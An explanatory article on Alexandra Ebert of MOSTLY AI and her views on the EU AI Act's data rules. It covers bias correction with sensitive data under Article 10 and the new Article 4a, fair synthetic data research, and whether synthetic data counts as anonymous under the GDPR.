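# Alexandra Ebert's views on the EU AI Act and data governance for AI

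## Who Alexandra Ebert is and what the AI Act requires of data

Alexandra Ebert is Chief AI and Data Democratization Officer at MOSTLY AI, a company in Vienna that makes software for producing synthetic data, meaning artificial records that keep the statistical patterns of real ones. She has commented on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, since it was a draft. She writes and speaks mainly about how good the data that companies use to build AI has to be, and how far synthetic data can help where real data is biased or off limits. She thinks it can help a great deal, and she recommends the technology, which her employer sells, to policymakers.

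### Ebert's roles

Ebert came to the AI Act through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law that governs personal data. She had started in marketing and economics and briefly tried software engineering, according to an October 2025 interview, Electronic Specifier's *MOSTLY AI*. She then persuaded a professor to supervise a thesis on how AI would develop in Europe under the GDPR. She interviewed experts and policymakers for it and spoke with a founder of MOSTLY AI. She became the company's Chief Trust Officer and held her present title by 2025.

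Her job combines policy and sales to an unusual degree. According to *Alexandra Ebert*, a biography from Vienna's technical university, TU Wien, she is responsible for dealing with regulators, the media and customers. She also co-wrote a research paper, *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup, 2021), which showed how to adjust a synthetic data generator so that its output reduces a chosen disparity, such as the income gap between men and women.

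Outside the company, Ebert chairs a synthetic data group at the IEEE, an engineering association that also publishes technical standards. According to its page, IEEE's *Synthetic Data*, the group aims to build a community, prepare a proposal for a privacy and accuracy standard, and help regulators understand the technology. It invites vendors, data protection authorities, academics and digital rights activists to join. Its main product so far is *Toward Practical Anonymity* (Boudewijn, Coyle and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by 13 authors, including Ebert. The paper recommends that the IEEE start work on a standard and includes a notice that it is not itself a standard.

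Ebert also belongs to an expert group on AI, data and privacy at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In Britain she sat on the Synthetic Data Expert Group of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The FCA chose the group's 21 members by open competition in early 2023, including people from Barclays, Mastercard and the UK's data protection regulator. The group closed in August 2025 with its second report, *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (FCA, 2025). The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the FCA's views and neither endorses nor condemns synthetic data. Ebert's membership shows that the FCA wanted to hear from her, which is some evidence of expertise, but not that it agreed with her.

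These bodies are open about where she works. The OECD's *Alexandra Ebert* profile lists her under "Business". Her commercial interest still matters because it aligns with much of her policy advice. If regulators accept synthetic data as anonymous, or as a remedy for a biased data set, MOSTLY AI can sell more. Her advice may still be right, and after years of working on the technology she will know things about it that a legislator doesn't. But claims about how well the product works need independent support.

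### What she has said, and what others said around her

Most of Ebert's public record on the AI Act consists of conversations, most of which she hosted. MOSTLY AI produces a podcast, originally called the *Data Democratization Podcast* and now the *AI & Data Democratization Podcast*, which had reached 53 episodes by March 2026. Many episodes don't concern the Act, and those that do mostly date from the years when the EU was still negotiating the text.

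In January 2022, for example, she interviewed Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who works on digital policy. In her introduction to MOSTLY AI's *Episode 24*, she raises the role of synthetic data in a European ecosystem "where data flows freely while privacy remains protected". The next guest was Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official. MOSTLY AI then interviewed Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank. Anything Ebert or a guest said about the Act in that period concerned a draft and may not apply to the law the EU adopted.

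There is less on record from around the Act's adoption. In May 2024, a few weeks before the Act took effect, Ebert joined Jones and Casovan (2024) for *EU AI Act compliance priorities*, a live broadcast by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. They discussed which organisations the law covered and what those organisations should do first. Ebert's later work focuses more on synthetic data, but episode 53 of her *AI & Data Democratization Podcast*, released on 27 March 2026, returns to European policy. The guest was Kai Zenner, who runs Voss's office.

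That episode shows how easy it is to credit Ebert with somebody else's opinion. The claim in its title, that the EU policy machine is broken and Brussels lacks courage, is Zenner's. Ebert chose the guest and presumably liked the line, but saying "I agree" while hosting an hour-long conversation is not the same as setting out a position, and it would be unfair to hold her to every sentence she didn't challenge.

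Company texts need the same care. In its notes to a 2021 episode, MOSTLY AI describes synthetic data as "exempt from GDPR" without stating any conditions. Ebert co-hosted the episode, but the notes are unsigned marketing copy. The white paper she chaired is far more careful and treats anonymity as something to establish case by case. Where the two conflict, the white paper is the better guide to her considered view, although she wrote it with 12 co-authors. The clearest evidence is what she says under her own name, as in ODSC's 2025 podcast interview *Beyond Real*: "We need to move beyond thinking of real data as the gold standard."

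### How the AI Act works

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sorts AI systems by the harm they could do, and the duties grow with the risk. It bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Companies may sell high-risk systems if those systems meet a long list of requirements. A third group has only transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* repeats an estimate from the time of the proposal that these make up 85% of AI systems.

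A system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I of the Act lists those laws). Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas and includes software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, register it in an EU database and govern its data properly. Ebert's work bears on this last duty, which applies only to high-risk systems, so a shop's recommendation engine would normally be exempt even if the shop's data were skewed.

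The duty is also not in force yet. The Act became law on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages: the first bans in February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and transparency rules in August 2026. Annex III systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026 as well. Six days before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect, as the law firm Cooley reported, and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates for high-risk systems:

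- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that Annex I covers

Most of the Act already applies, and the National Law Review warned companies against reading the amendment as a general pause. But the amendment did delay the data rules, and as of December 2026 no authority has had the power to enforce them. Any claim by Ebert or anyone else that a given method satisfies these rules is therefore a prediction about how regulators will interpret the text.

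### What Article 10 asks for

Those rules are in Article 10, which covers the data a company uses to train a high-risk system, validate it (tune and check it during development) and test it at the end. If a system doesn't learn from data, the article covers only the test data. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page has two main parts, one about process and one about the data themselves.

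The process part requires companies to manage their data to suit the system's purpose. They must consider where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected. They must state their assumptions about what the data measures and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. They must also look for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them.

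Article 10 adds that bias matters especially where a system's outputs feed into its later inputs. For example, if a bank's model rejects most applicants from one district, the bank never learns whether those people would have repaid. Its data may then look cleaner each year, but they include fewer and fewer good borrowers from that district for training the next model.

The other part sets the standard for the data. They must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose, and their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the company means to use the system. A credit model for Portugal, for example, needs data that reflect Portuguese borrowers. A company may meet the standard with several data sets together, so one can make up for what another lacks.

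The qualifiers in that sentence make the requirement possible to meet, since no large data set is free of errors. The Commission's own summary, on the same page, omits them and describes data sets that are "representative, and free of errors". The adopted wording requires serious effort and a good enough match. It gives no number for "sufficiently", so companies and regulators are left to argue about what is enough, and vendors have room to offer an answer.

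The Digital Omnibus also deleted the article's fifth paragraph, which covered using sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to correct bias. The text now refers to a separate Article 4a.

### Personal data and how synthetic data is made

A company that follows Article 10 usually has to follow the GDPR too, because the records it wants to examine are about people. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Removing the names from a table is rarely enough to make the GDPR stop applying, since a birth date, a postcode and a job title may together identify someone. Storing, consulting and erasing data all count as "processing" under the law. Each use needs a lawful basis under the GDPR, such as the person's consent.

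Companies want anonymous data because they fall outside the law. Older anonymization methods alter the real records, for example by hiding some columns or replacing exact ages with ten-year bands. But each altered row still belongs to a real person, whom an attacker can try to identify. Boudewijn and colleagues point out that preventing this can require so many changes that the data are no longer useful.

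Synthetic data generation drops the real rows altogether. Take a bank with a table of customers, one row each, and columns for age, postcode, income, account balance and missed loan payments. Making a synthetic version goes roughly like this:

1. The bank establishes that it may use the table for this purpose. The rows are personal data, and training a model on them is processing, even if the aim is to end up with anonymous records.
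2. It trains a generator, a machine learning model, on the table. The generator learns how the values in each column are spread and how the columns relate, for instance how missed payments vary with income. Training reduces a "loss", a number that measures how far the model's picture is from the real distributions.
3. Privacy safeguards keep very unusual records from leaving a trace. Ebert's example is a billionaire's bank account.
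4. The bank draws new rows from the generator. Each describes an invented customer, and no row matches a particular real one. The bank can draw as many as it likes.
5. It tests the result. To see whether the data are useful, it can train a credit model on the synthetic rows and try it on real ones. To see whether they are safe, it can simulate an attacker who uses them to learn something about a real customer.

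Ebert's account, as Electronic Specifier reports it, describes training the generator, applying safeguards and generating new rows. It omits the lawful basis and the testing, which the white paper covers at length. These are the parts that take a customer time and money. They also determine whether the finished table is anonymous, because a generator can learn its training data in such detail that facts about real people appear in the output.

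The same article says that synthetic data preserves around 99.5% of the information in the original. It doesn't explain what the percentage measures or which data it was measured on, so the figure is hard to use. Boudewijn and colleagues instead describe a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Perfect privacy would require random data with no use, while perfect usefulness would amount to copying the original. Every synthetic table falls between these extremes, and the right balance depends on what the bank wants to do with it. They hold that synthetic data offers a much better trade-off than methods that mask real records.

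The privacy safeguards raise a difficulty for Ebert's argument. In the interview she criticises older anonymisation for deleting unusual records: "You lose the minorities." The complaint is fair and relevant to Article 10, since data without minorities are hardly representative. But by her own account, the generator also leaves out unique records and "a handful of rare medical cases" while keeping the broader patterns. The two methods therefore differ in degree, depending on how many people must share a trait before the generator picks it up. If a bank's customers include 40,000 pensioners and six people with a particular disability, the synthetic table will very likely include pensioners but may well omit people with that disability, and a credit model trained on it would then learn nothing about them.

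## Using sensitive data to find and correct bias

A bank has to know which customers are disabled to check whether its credit model treats them fairly. Disability counts as sensitive data, which the GDPR generally forbids companies to use. Ebert complained about this problem when the AI Act was still a draft, and the Act now contains a permission meant to resolve it.

### Ebert's case

Ebert made the argument in two podcast conversations published in January 2022. In MOSTLY AI's *The EU roadmap for AI with Axel Voss, MEP*, she told Voss that algorithmic discrimination often starts with a lack of representative data, and that privacy rules contribute to this by restricting access to data. She said organisations are not allowed to use certain personal attributes, but can never measure whether an algorithm works for everyone without those attributes. She added that large organisations sometimes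 use privacy as a pretext to keep auditors and regulators away from their systems. She proposed synthetic data with plenty of examples from minority groups, which an auditor could run through a system to see how it treats those groups.

In the next episode, MOSTLY AI's *The end of AI ethics* (2022), she told Nemitz she was "really positively surprised" that Article 10 of the draft allowed companies to use sensitive attributes to monitor and reduce bias. She thought earlier laws had made developers work without that data.

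Her point about measurement is well supported. Deleting the ethnicity column from a data set doesn't make a model neutral, because other columns can stand in for it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2024) gives the example of a Dutch agency that pays higher grants to students who live away from home. The agency looks for fraud using a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' house. To learn whether these factors reveal ethnicity, it needs to know the students' ethnicity. It can then check how each factor correlates with ethnicity and try to predict ethnicity from all three together, since factors that seem harmless separately may reveal it in combination. Public statistics by postcode aren't enough, because they describe the general population and not the students who receive grants.

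The example simplifies a real audit. The auditors had no ethnicity data, so they tested for bias against groups that discrimination law doesn't specifically protect. Such tests can give a first impression, but they can't show whether the system disadvantages a particular ethnic group.

Still, developers could always test for some kinds of bias. EU discrimination directives protect six characteristics: age, disability, gender, religion or belief, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so a company with an ordinary lawful basis could test for bias against women or older people. For the other four, it could ask for explicit consent, but van Bekkum notes that valid consent is often impossible to get. Someone applying for a mortgage, for instance, may feel unable to refuse the bank.

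Ebert's claim that privacy law helps to cause the gaps in the data is harder to support in general. In one of the best-known cases, Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool trained on ten years of CVs. Most of the CVs came from men because men dominated the industry, and looser privacy rules would not have produced more from women. Even a data set that includes everyone can teach a model to discriminate if it accurately records a history of unfair treatment. Ebert recognises this problem too. She told Nemitz that companies train AI on historical data that is often biased, and her answer, fair synthetic data, means changing the data rather than collecting more.

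### The permission the EU adopted

The permission that survived the negotiations, Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems, and only the search for bias that Article 10 requires of them. Even then, the use of sensitive data had to be "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum interprets that phrase using case law from the EU's Court of Justice, which requires a precisely defined purpose and the least intrusive method that works. A bank would have to decide which bias it was looking for, and it should use only a sample of its customers if that was enough for the test.

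The company also had to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- The company puts technical limits on re-use and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound to confidentiality may see the data.
- It does not send the data to other parties or let them look at it.
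- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

These are sensible protections for the people in the data, but they make some useful checks difficult. Suppose a software firm sells a hiring tool to 50 employers. Whether the tool discriminates depends partly on who applies to each employer and what the employer does with the scores. The firm can't share its sensitive data with the employers, and Article 10(5) gave the employers no permission to collect their own. Van Bekkum also reads the permission as covering only bias in the development data, so it would not cover bias that appears when somebody uses a system in a setting it wasn't designed for. Because of the deletion rule, a company that wants to repeat its test two years later may have to collect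 the data again.

Even if it met all six conditions, the company still needed an ordinary lawful basis under the GDPR. Van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible basis, because Article 10 requires the provider to look for bias and the provider processes the data to comply.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the permission to a new Article 4a and opening it to many more companies. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), does both. Providers of high-risk systems keep the permission under the same six conditions. Article 4a extends the permission, under those conditions, to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of all other AI systems and models. According to the preamble, users can also introduce bias, and harmful bias can arise in other systems, such as tools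 that score applications for public permits.

In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Breeze, a Dutch dating app, that it could and must adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Van Bekkum pointed out that Breeze could not use Article 10(5) to process the ethnicity data it needed, because a dating app is not a high-risk system. Article 4a has a wider scope and would let Breeze process that data if it met the conditions.

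The wording became stricter before it was adopted. In January 2026, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), a set of slides for a Council working group, described the added permission as limited to "necessary and proportionate" processing. Mondaq reported that the EU's data protection authorities listed sensitive data for bias detection among their key concerns that month. Under the adopted text, the processing must be strictly necessary, whoever carries it out.

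Article 4a has applied since the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems don't have to look for bias until December 2027 at the earliest, but the EU wanted them to be able to prepare lawfully. So companies can already use the permission that Ebert welcomed in draft, and it covers far more of them than Article 10(5) would have.

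Article 4a states that it does not oblige the newcomers to look for bias, so a company that does so voluntarily can't cite the AI Act as its legal obligation under the GDPR. It will probably have to claim a "legitimate interest" instead. People can object to processing on that basis, and Van Bekkum warns that if too many do, the remaining data may no longer be representative enough to test for bias.

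### Which definition of fairness the law requires

Article 4a lets a company measure how its system treats different groups, but those measurements can't determine what treatment would be fair. The Act doesn't define bias or specify which biases a company must remove. Ebert told Nemitz that legal ideas of fairness can conflict when translated into mathematics, so that no system can satisfy them all. She was still trying to work out how developers can tell which differences the law counts as bias and which ones the company may decide for itself.

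The conflict is easiest to see with a lender that never makes a mistake. Take two groups of 100 loan applicants. In group A, 60 people would repay, and in group B, 30 would. A bank with a perfect predictor approves exactly those 90 people. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to. But group A's approval rate is twice group B's, which violates statistical parity, the rule that each group should have the same approval rate. If the bank has to approve equal numbers, these are some of its options:

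| Approved in A / B | Would repay, but rejected | Would default, but approved |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 / 30 | 30 in group A | 0 |
| 45 / 45 | 15 in group A | 15 in group B |
| 60 / 60 | 0 | 30 in group B |

Every equal split in the table produces 30 mistakes, the difference between the 60 people in group A and the 30 in group B who would repay. Giving each group fewer than 30 loans or more than 60 produces more mistakes. Better technology can't reduce this, because the predictor is already perfect. The bank can only choose whether the mistakes hurt creditworthy people in group A who get no loan, or the bank itself and the people in group B who take on debts they can't repay.

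EU law doesn't prescribe a row of the table. It forbids direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It also forbids indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage without good justification. Approving 60 and 30 could lead to a claim of indirect discrimination, and the bank would have to justify its rule. Approving 45 and 45 means turning down 15 creditworthy people who would have got a loan if they were in group B, which looks a lot like direct discrimination. A court would also ask where the 60 and the 30 come from. If group B repays less often because the bank charges it higher interest, the bank has helped to cause the difference in repayment that it relies on.

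Nemitz answered that Europe has decades of case law on equal treatment, and that developers should work with people who know it. He said that if developers can't program the legal test into a system, they should tell buyers plainly and have the system hand the decision to a human at that point. He took the idea of handing over the decision from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and didn't regard it as a failure, since mathematics has limits in describing the world.

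That is good advice about responsibility. But a loan officer faces the same table, and deciding applicant by applicant doesn't solve the problem it shows. Somebody at the bank still has to choose a policy and be ready to defend it. Ebert asked what the law requires that person to decide, and Nemitz answered only who should decide. Her question remains open, and Van Bekkum still describes the legal weight of fairness metrics as controversial.

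Ebert also gave Nemitz an example of an equality rule with an unwelcome effect, which she had heard from a statistics professor at Imperial College London. Car insurers used to charge young men more than young women because the men drove more dangerously. After the Court of Justice struck down the clause that allowed this, women's premiums rose. Ebert asked whether the intention was to make insurance more expensive for a group that already earns less.

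The directive that contained the clause dates from 2004, and the Court ruled in March 2011, in a case known as Test-Achats. The ruling took effect in December 2012. Ebert mistakenly placed the directive in about 2014 and the ruling in 2012.

Her point still holds after the correction, but it is narrower than it first appears. Suppose an insurer expects to pay out €400 a year for the average young woman and €600 for the average young man, and insures equal numbers of each. A single premium that covers the claims is €500, so women pay €100 more than before, but a careful man no longer pays extra for the way other men drive. Ebert was looking at the effect on women as a group, while the ban on pricing by sex protects each customer from being judged by group averages. Higher premiums for women were a predictable result of that choice. The case also concerns using sex to set prices, whereas Article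 4a concerns using sensitive data, which doesn't include sex, to check for bias.

### Fair synthetic data

If a company decides that two groups should have equal outcomes, it can build that decision into its training data. Ebert told Nemitz that synthetic data could reflect the world as the organisation using the data would like it to be. Nemitz was interested, and imagined a company whose successful employees had mostly been men. The company could add synthetic records of women to its data so that its recruiting software would stop favouring men. Ebert called this early research. She meant work such as the short paper she had written with Tiwald and Soukup for a 2021 workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

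To the generator's usual loss, which tracks accuracy, Tiwald and colleagues added a second one that grows as the output departs from statistical parity. The generator then minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = (weight 1 × accuracy loss) + (weight 2 × fairness loss)

Raising the second weight makes the groups more equal but the data less faithful. The user sets the weights and so decides how much realism to give up.

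They tried this on one data set, UCI Adult, which contains US census records and is often used to test models that predict high income. In the original data, about 10% of women and 30% of men were high earners, a ratio of 0.33. Across 50 runs with the fairness loss, the synthetic data had about 22% and 25%, a ratio of 0.88. That meets the "four-fifths rule", a threshold of 0.8 that comes from American employment practice and has no special status in EU law. The overall share of high earners stayed the same because the share rose among women and fell among men.

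Next they trained simple models to predict income, some on the real data and some on the fair synthetic data, and tested them on real people who were not in the training data. The models trained on fair data gave men and women much more similar scores. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 85.5% to 84.1%, and the paper describes the models' performance as very competitive. But high accuracy is easy to reach here, because a model that labelled everybody a low earner would be right about three quarters of the time. The F1 score, which measures how well a model finds the high earners without mislabelling low earners, dropped from 67.0% to 59.8%, enough for a lender to notice.

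Tiwald and colleagues also tested whether bias could return through a proxy by adding an artificial column with the value 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. In the fair data, the column still tracked sex, but its link with income was much weaker. This supports Ebert's general argument, since the generator could weaken the link only because it had access to the sex column.

Real proxies are harder to handle because they carry information of their own. Suppose the women in a table work fewer paid hours than the men, and longer hours go with higher income. If the generator keeps both patterns but also makes men and women equally likely to be high earners, then at some levels of working hours, synthetic women must be more likely to be high earners than synthetic men who work the same hours. A model trained on the data may learn this new disparity.

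A similar problem arises with more than one protected attribute, because data can look fair by sex and by race while women of one race remain far behind. The paper therefore balanced four combinations of sex and race together, which narrowed the gaps considerably but did not close them.

This is thin evidence for a product because it covers only one data set and one definition of fairness. The paper doesn't compare fair synthetic data with ordinary synthetic data, so a reader can't tell how much of the lost performance comes from the fairness loss and how much from using synthetic records at all. It also reports no privacy test. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) cites a 2022 workshop paper titled "Fair synthetic data does not necessarily lead to fair models". One reason is that equal shares of high earners in the training data don't guarantee equal approval rates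 at whatever cut-off a bank later chooses. In February 2025, van Bekkum judged that methods for preventing discrimination were still not mature.

Even a perfect version of the method would change only the data, not what the women in the census earn. If a bank uses the fair data to estimate its customers' incomes, it will tend to overestimate women's incomes and may lend some of them more than they can repay. An auditor who receives only the fair data can't discover that there was a pay gap.

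The case for altering the data is stronger in Nemitz's hiring example, where the records show whom managers promoted. If the managers were prejudiced, correcting the records may make them a more accurate guide to who would do the job well. Income is a fact, so changing it makes the data less accurate. This could matter under Article 10, because a company that trains a high-risk system on fair synthetic data will have to explain why records that deliberately misstate women's incomes still count as "sufficiently representative".

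## Synthetic data under the AI Act and the GDPR

Fair synthetic data is a special case. Ebert argues mainly for the ordinary kind, which copies the patterns in a data set unchanged, so that people can work with a substitute for records they aren't allowed to see. The AI Act mentions synthetic data by name, which helps her argument. But the biggest legal advantage she and her company claim is that synthetic data is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. Whether it is anonymous depends on how a company made it and who holds it.

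### Ebert's case for opening up data

In the Voss episode, published by MOSTLY AI, Ebert said that AI developers need only general patterns, but that the data must be detailed enough to show them. She thinks older anonymisation methods give developers too little detail and customers too little protection. She told Tech.eu in *The future of AI innovation starts with synthetic data* (2025) that a company with 10,000 data points on each customer may have to cut them to three or five. Even so, she said, the merchant and date of three card payments are often enough to re-identify 80% of customers.

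Her most persuasive example is cancer research. She told Voss that MOSTLY AI was working with a public sector organisation to synthesise the records of millions of cancer patients, which researchers couldn't access for privacy reasons. If the records showed that doctors in one region tend to find cancers late, the health service could improve early diagnosis there. Researchers could spot that pattern without knowing who any of the patients are. Ebert was describing work in progress, so her example illustrates the purpose of the method but isn't evidence of how well it worked.

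A start-up that wants to sell software to a bank has a similar problem, because it needs realistic transaction data to build and test its product. Ebert, speaking as a vendor of synthetic data, told Tech.eu that by her estimate traditional anonymisation takes months and synthetic data cuts this to one or two business days.

Ebert has had some encouragement from regulators. In a June 2021 episode from MOSTLY AI, she said that Norway's data protection authority had fined an organisation for testing software on real personal data when synthetic data would have been enough. Software testing is an easy case, though, because the data often only need the right format, while medical research also needs the patterns in the data to be true.

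Ebert complains that organisations hide behind privacy when asked to share data, as well as in audits. She told Electronic Specifier that data owners use privacy as "a shield" when governments ask for data, and that policymakers should consider the downsides of not sharing it. Synthetic data would remove this excuse for both audits and data requests. She argues that auditors can't rely on reading the code alone and have to see what the system does with data. She suggested inventing unusual people, such as a 90-year-old who still works, to see how a public agency's algorithm would treat them.

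This works well for some tests, such as giving a credit model two invented applicants who differ only in age and comparing their scores. But to find out whether the model wrongly rejects disabled people more often than others, the auditor has to know who would have repaid. In a synthetic table, the generator supplies that answer based on what it learned from the bank's records. If the bank also made the table, the auditor is relying on the company under audit for the test data. An independent party should at least compare the table with the real records.

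Her claim that synthetic data can fill gaps for minorities needs a similar qualification. A generator can turn 40 records of blind customers into 4,000 synthetic ones, but these contain no more information about blind customers than the original 40. The privacy safeguards also remove the smallest groups. Ebert told Tech.eu that the software would remove five people with an extremely rare disease but could keep patterns shared by 20, 30 or 50 people. Synthetic cancer records could therefore help researchers study common tumours but be useless for studying the rarest ones.

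### How synthetic data entered the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already let providers use sensitive data to correct bias, but it didn't require them to consider synthetic data first. In regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop AI under a regulator's supervision, the proposal let a company re-use personal data for certain public interest projects only if "anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data" would not be enough.

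Ebert recorded her conversation with Voss that December. Voss recalled that Ebert had introduced him to synthetic data. He called it "a wonderful idea" and hoped to bring it into the AI Act. He was then steering a report through Parliament's special committee on AI, and Ebert was pleased that the draft recommended synthetic data. In MOSTLY AI's *Stop relying on the Brussels Effect*, another 2022 episode, Renda told her that policymakers had done "zero work" on synthetic data. She disagreed, pointing to the committee and to MOSTLY AI's work with the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

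Parliament's 2023 text let providers use sensitive data only if they could not find and correct bias effectively by processing "synthetic or anonymised data". The Commission had left out this condition. The adopted Act widened the wording to "other data, including synthetic or anonymised data", and the condition moved to Article 4a with the rest of the permission in 2026.

Voss's remarks show that Ebert had explained the technology to him and that, as a legislator, he liked it and wanted it in the law. That isn't enough to trace the clause to her, because he didn't say who drafted it and the Commission had put very similar words in its sandbox rules months before the conversation.

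### Whether the Act makes companies use it

An unsigned post on MOSTLY AI's blog concludes from Parliament's text that a provider able to detect and correct bias with synthetic or anonymised data "is required to do so".

This is partly right, because a provider can't use the Act's permission to process real ethnicity or health records if synthetic data would work. Providers therefore have to consider synthetic data before relying on the permission, which benefits companies that sell it.

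But the clause limits a permission, and a company can respect the limit without using synthetic data. The adopted wording gives synthetic data as one example of "other data". A bank could instead use conventionally anonymised records, if they were good enough, or one of the techniques Van Bekkum mentions that need less sensitive data, such as methods based on proxies. A company with its customers' valid explicit consent can use the GDPR's own exception and presumably doesn't need the Act's permission. The clause also doesn't apply if a bank is testing for bias by sex or age, which are not sensitive data.

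The Act also sets no standard for "effectively". If a test on real records would find a gap of four percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and a test on synthetic records finds a gap of three, the company and its regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the synthetic test was good enough.

The post also suggests that companies can't comply with the Act at all without effective anonymisation tools. In support, it quotes a passage from the preamble to Parliament's text, which it presents as extending the use of synthetic data to privacy protection in general. The passage doesn't mention synthetic data. It recommends anonymisation, encryption and technology that brings the algorithm to the data, so that nobody has to copy or transmit the raw records. A company that adopts the last of these may have less need for synthetic data.

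### Synthetic ethnicity has to come from real ethnicity

The clause is also somewhat circular. For example, a bank may want to know whether its credit model disadvantages an ethnic minority but have no record of anyone's ethnicity. A generator trained on the bank's table can't produce a meaningful ethnicity column, because the table has no ethnicity data to learn from. The bank could assign ethnicities at random, but they would be unrelated to income or postcode, so the test would find no real pattern of bias however unfair the model was.

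To get a useful column, the bank has to obtain the ethnicity of some real customers, say 5,000. Synthetic data was supposed to make that processing unnecessary. Read literally, the clause defeats itself, because the bank may not use real ethnicity data if synthetic data would work, but it needs the real data to make the synthetic data.

Van Bekkum answers that a provider may need the permission in order to generate synthetic data. This reading is sensible, because the bank can't choose an alternative that doesn't exist yet. But it weakens the case for synthetic data as a way to avoid using sensitive records. Once the bank has 5,000 real records, it can run its bias test on them directly, and a synthetic copy could only add error.

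The copy becomes more useful afterwards, because the bank must delete the real records and can't share them. Van Bekkum notes that the bank may still create synthetic or anonymised data. If the copy is truly anonymous, the bank could use it to test the next version of its model or give it to an auditor, although it would describe the customers of a few years ago.

Van Bekkum thinks a provider may receive anonymised data from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. The office could train the generator and give the bank only the synthetic data. The bank would then never see anyone's ethnicity, but the office would still need real records of people who resemble the bank's customers.

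### When synthetic data is anonymous

Training a generator on personal data counts as processing, so the company needs a lawful basis even if the output is anonymous. Boudewijn and colleagues suggest that a "legitimate interest" may be enough. The company would have to weigh its interest against its customers', and it may have to tell them and let them opt out. If the table contains health or ethnicity data, the company also needs an exception to the ban on using such data. The trained generator may itself be personal data if an attacker could reconstruct real records from it, though Boudewijn and colleagues caution that this may not be feasible with more complex models.

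Under the GDPR's preamble, the finished table is itself personal data if someone could identify a person from it by means "reasonably likely to be used", taking into account cost and time. Lawyers have disagreed about whose means count. Some take an absolute view, that data are anonymous only if nobody could identify anyone from them, and others a relative view, that it depends on who holds the data and what other information they can get.

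Ebert discussed this in the June 2021 episode with Behrang Raji, who worked for Hamburg's data protection authority and was speaking in a personal capacity. Raji expected regulators to take the absolute view, and doubted that synthetic data would count as anonymous if the company kept the original records. Ebert answered that an employee could look at both tables and still not single anyone out. Raji said the data would be anonymous if that was true.

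Ebert was describing a generator that works as intended. Boudewijn and colleagues warn that deep learning generators are prone to memorising their training data and may reproduce real records. An employee with both the real and synthetic tables could easily find these records. A match doesn't prove a leak, because in a table with only postcode, sex and job title, some synthetic rows will match real people by chance. But the bank should worry if a row matches a real customer across hundreds of columns and a year of transactions.

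The law has since moved in Ebert's direction. In April 2026, SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, published *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an interview with two researchers from the risk management company DNV about their law journal article. One of them, Vibeke Binz Vallevik, says that synthetic data can "very often" count as anonymous, depending on how it was made and who has access to other information. The interview also describes a recent European court ruling that focuses on whether re-identification is reasonably likely rather than technically possible. That makes Raji's strict test less likely to prevail. It also means that the same table could be anonymous when a researcher holds it but personal data when the bank does.

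The AI Act doesn't settle whether synthetic data is personal data. Its sandbox rules refer to "anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data", which implies that synthetic data is never personal. Van Bekkum calls such phrases slips of the pen and finds nothing else in the Act on the subject. MOSTLY AI sensibly argues in its blog post that only synthetic data that is also anonymous would serve the purpose of the bias clause.

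MOSTLY AI has been less careful elsewhere. It called synthetic data "exempt from GDPR" in the notes for its podcast episode *GDPR, the new European AI regulation, and the privacy landscape*. In the episode, the guest, data protection lawyer Axel von dem Bussche, said the GDPR stops applying only once nobody can link the information to a person. Ebert also spoke loosely when she asked whether synthetic data was one way to "circumvent all these regulatory burdens". In 2025, Boudewijn and colleagues, including Ebert, wrote that it is "almost certainly not accurate" to call data anonymous simply because they are synthetic.

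Yet in February of that year, Ebert had told Tech.eu that MOSTLY AI's customers don't need to decide how to protect privacy. She said the safeguards switch on automatically for any data set "to ensure complete anonymity". The white paper that followed eight months later contradicts this. According to the paper, some risk always remains, nobody can make general claims about how private synthetic data is, and a generator that passes its tests on one data set may fail on another.

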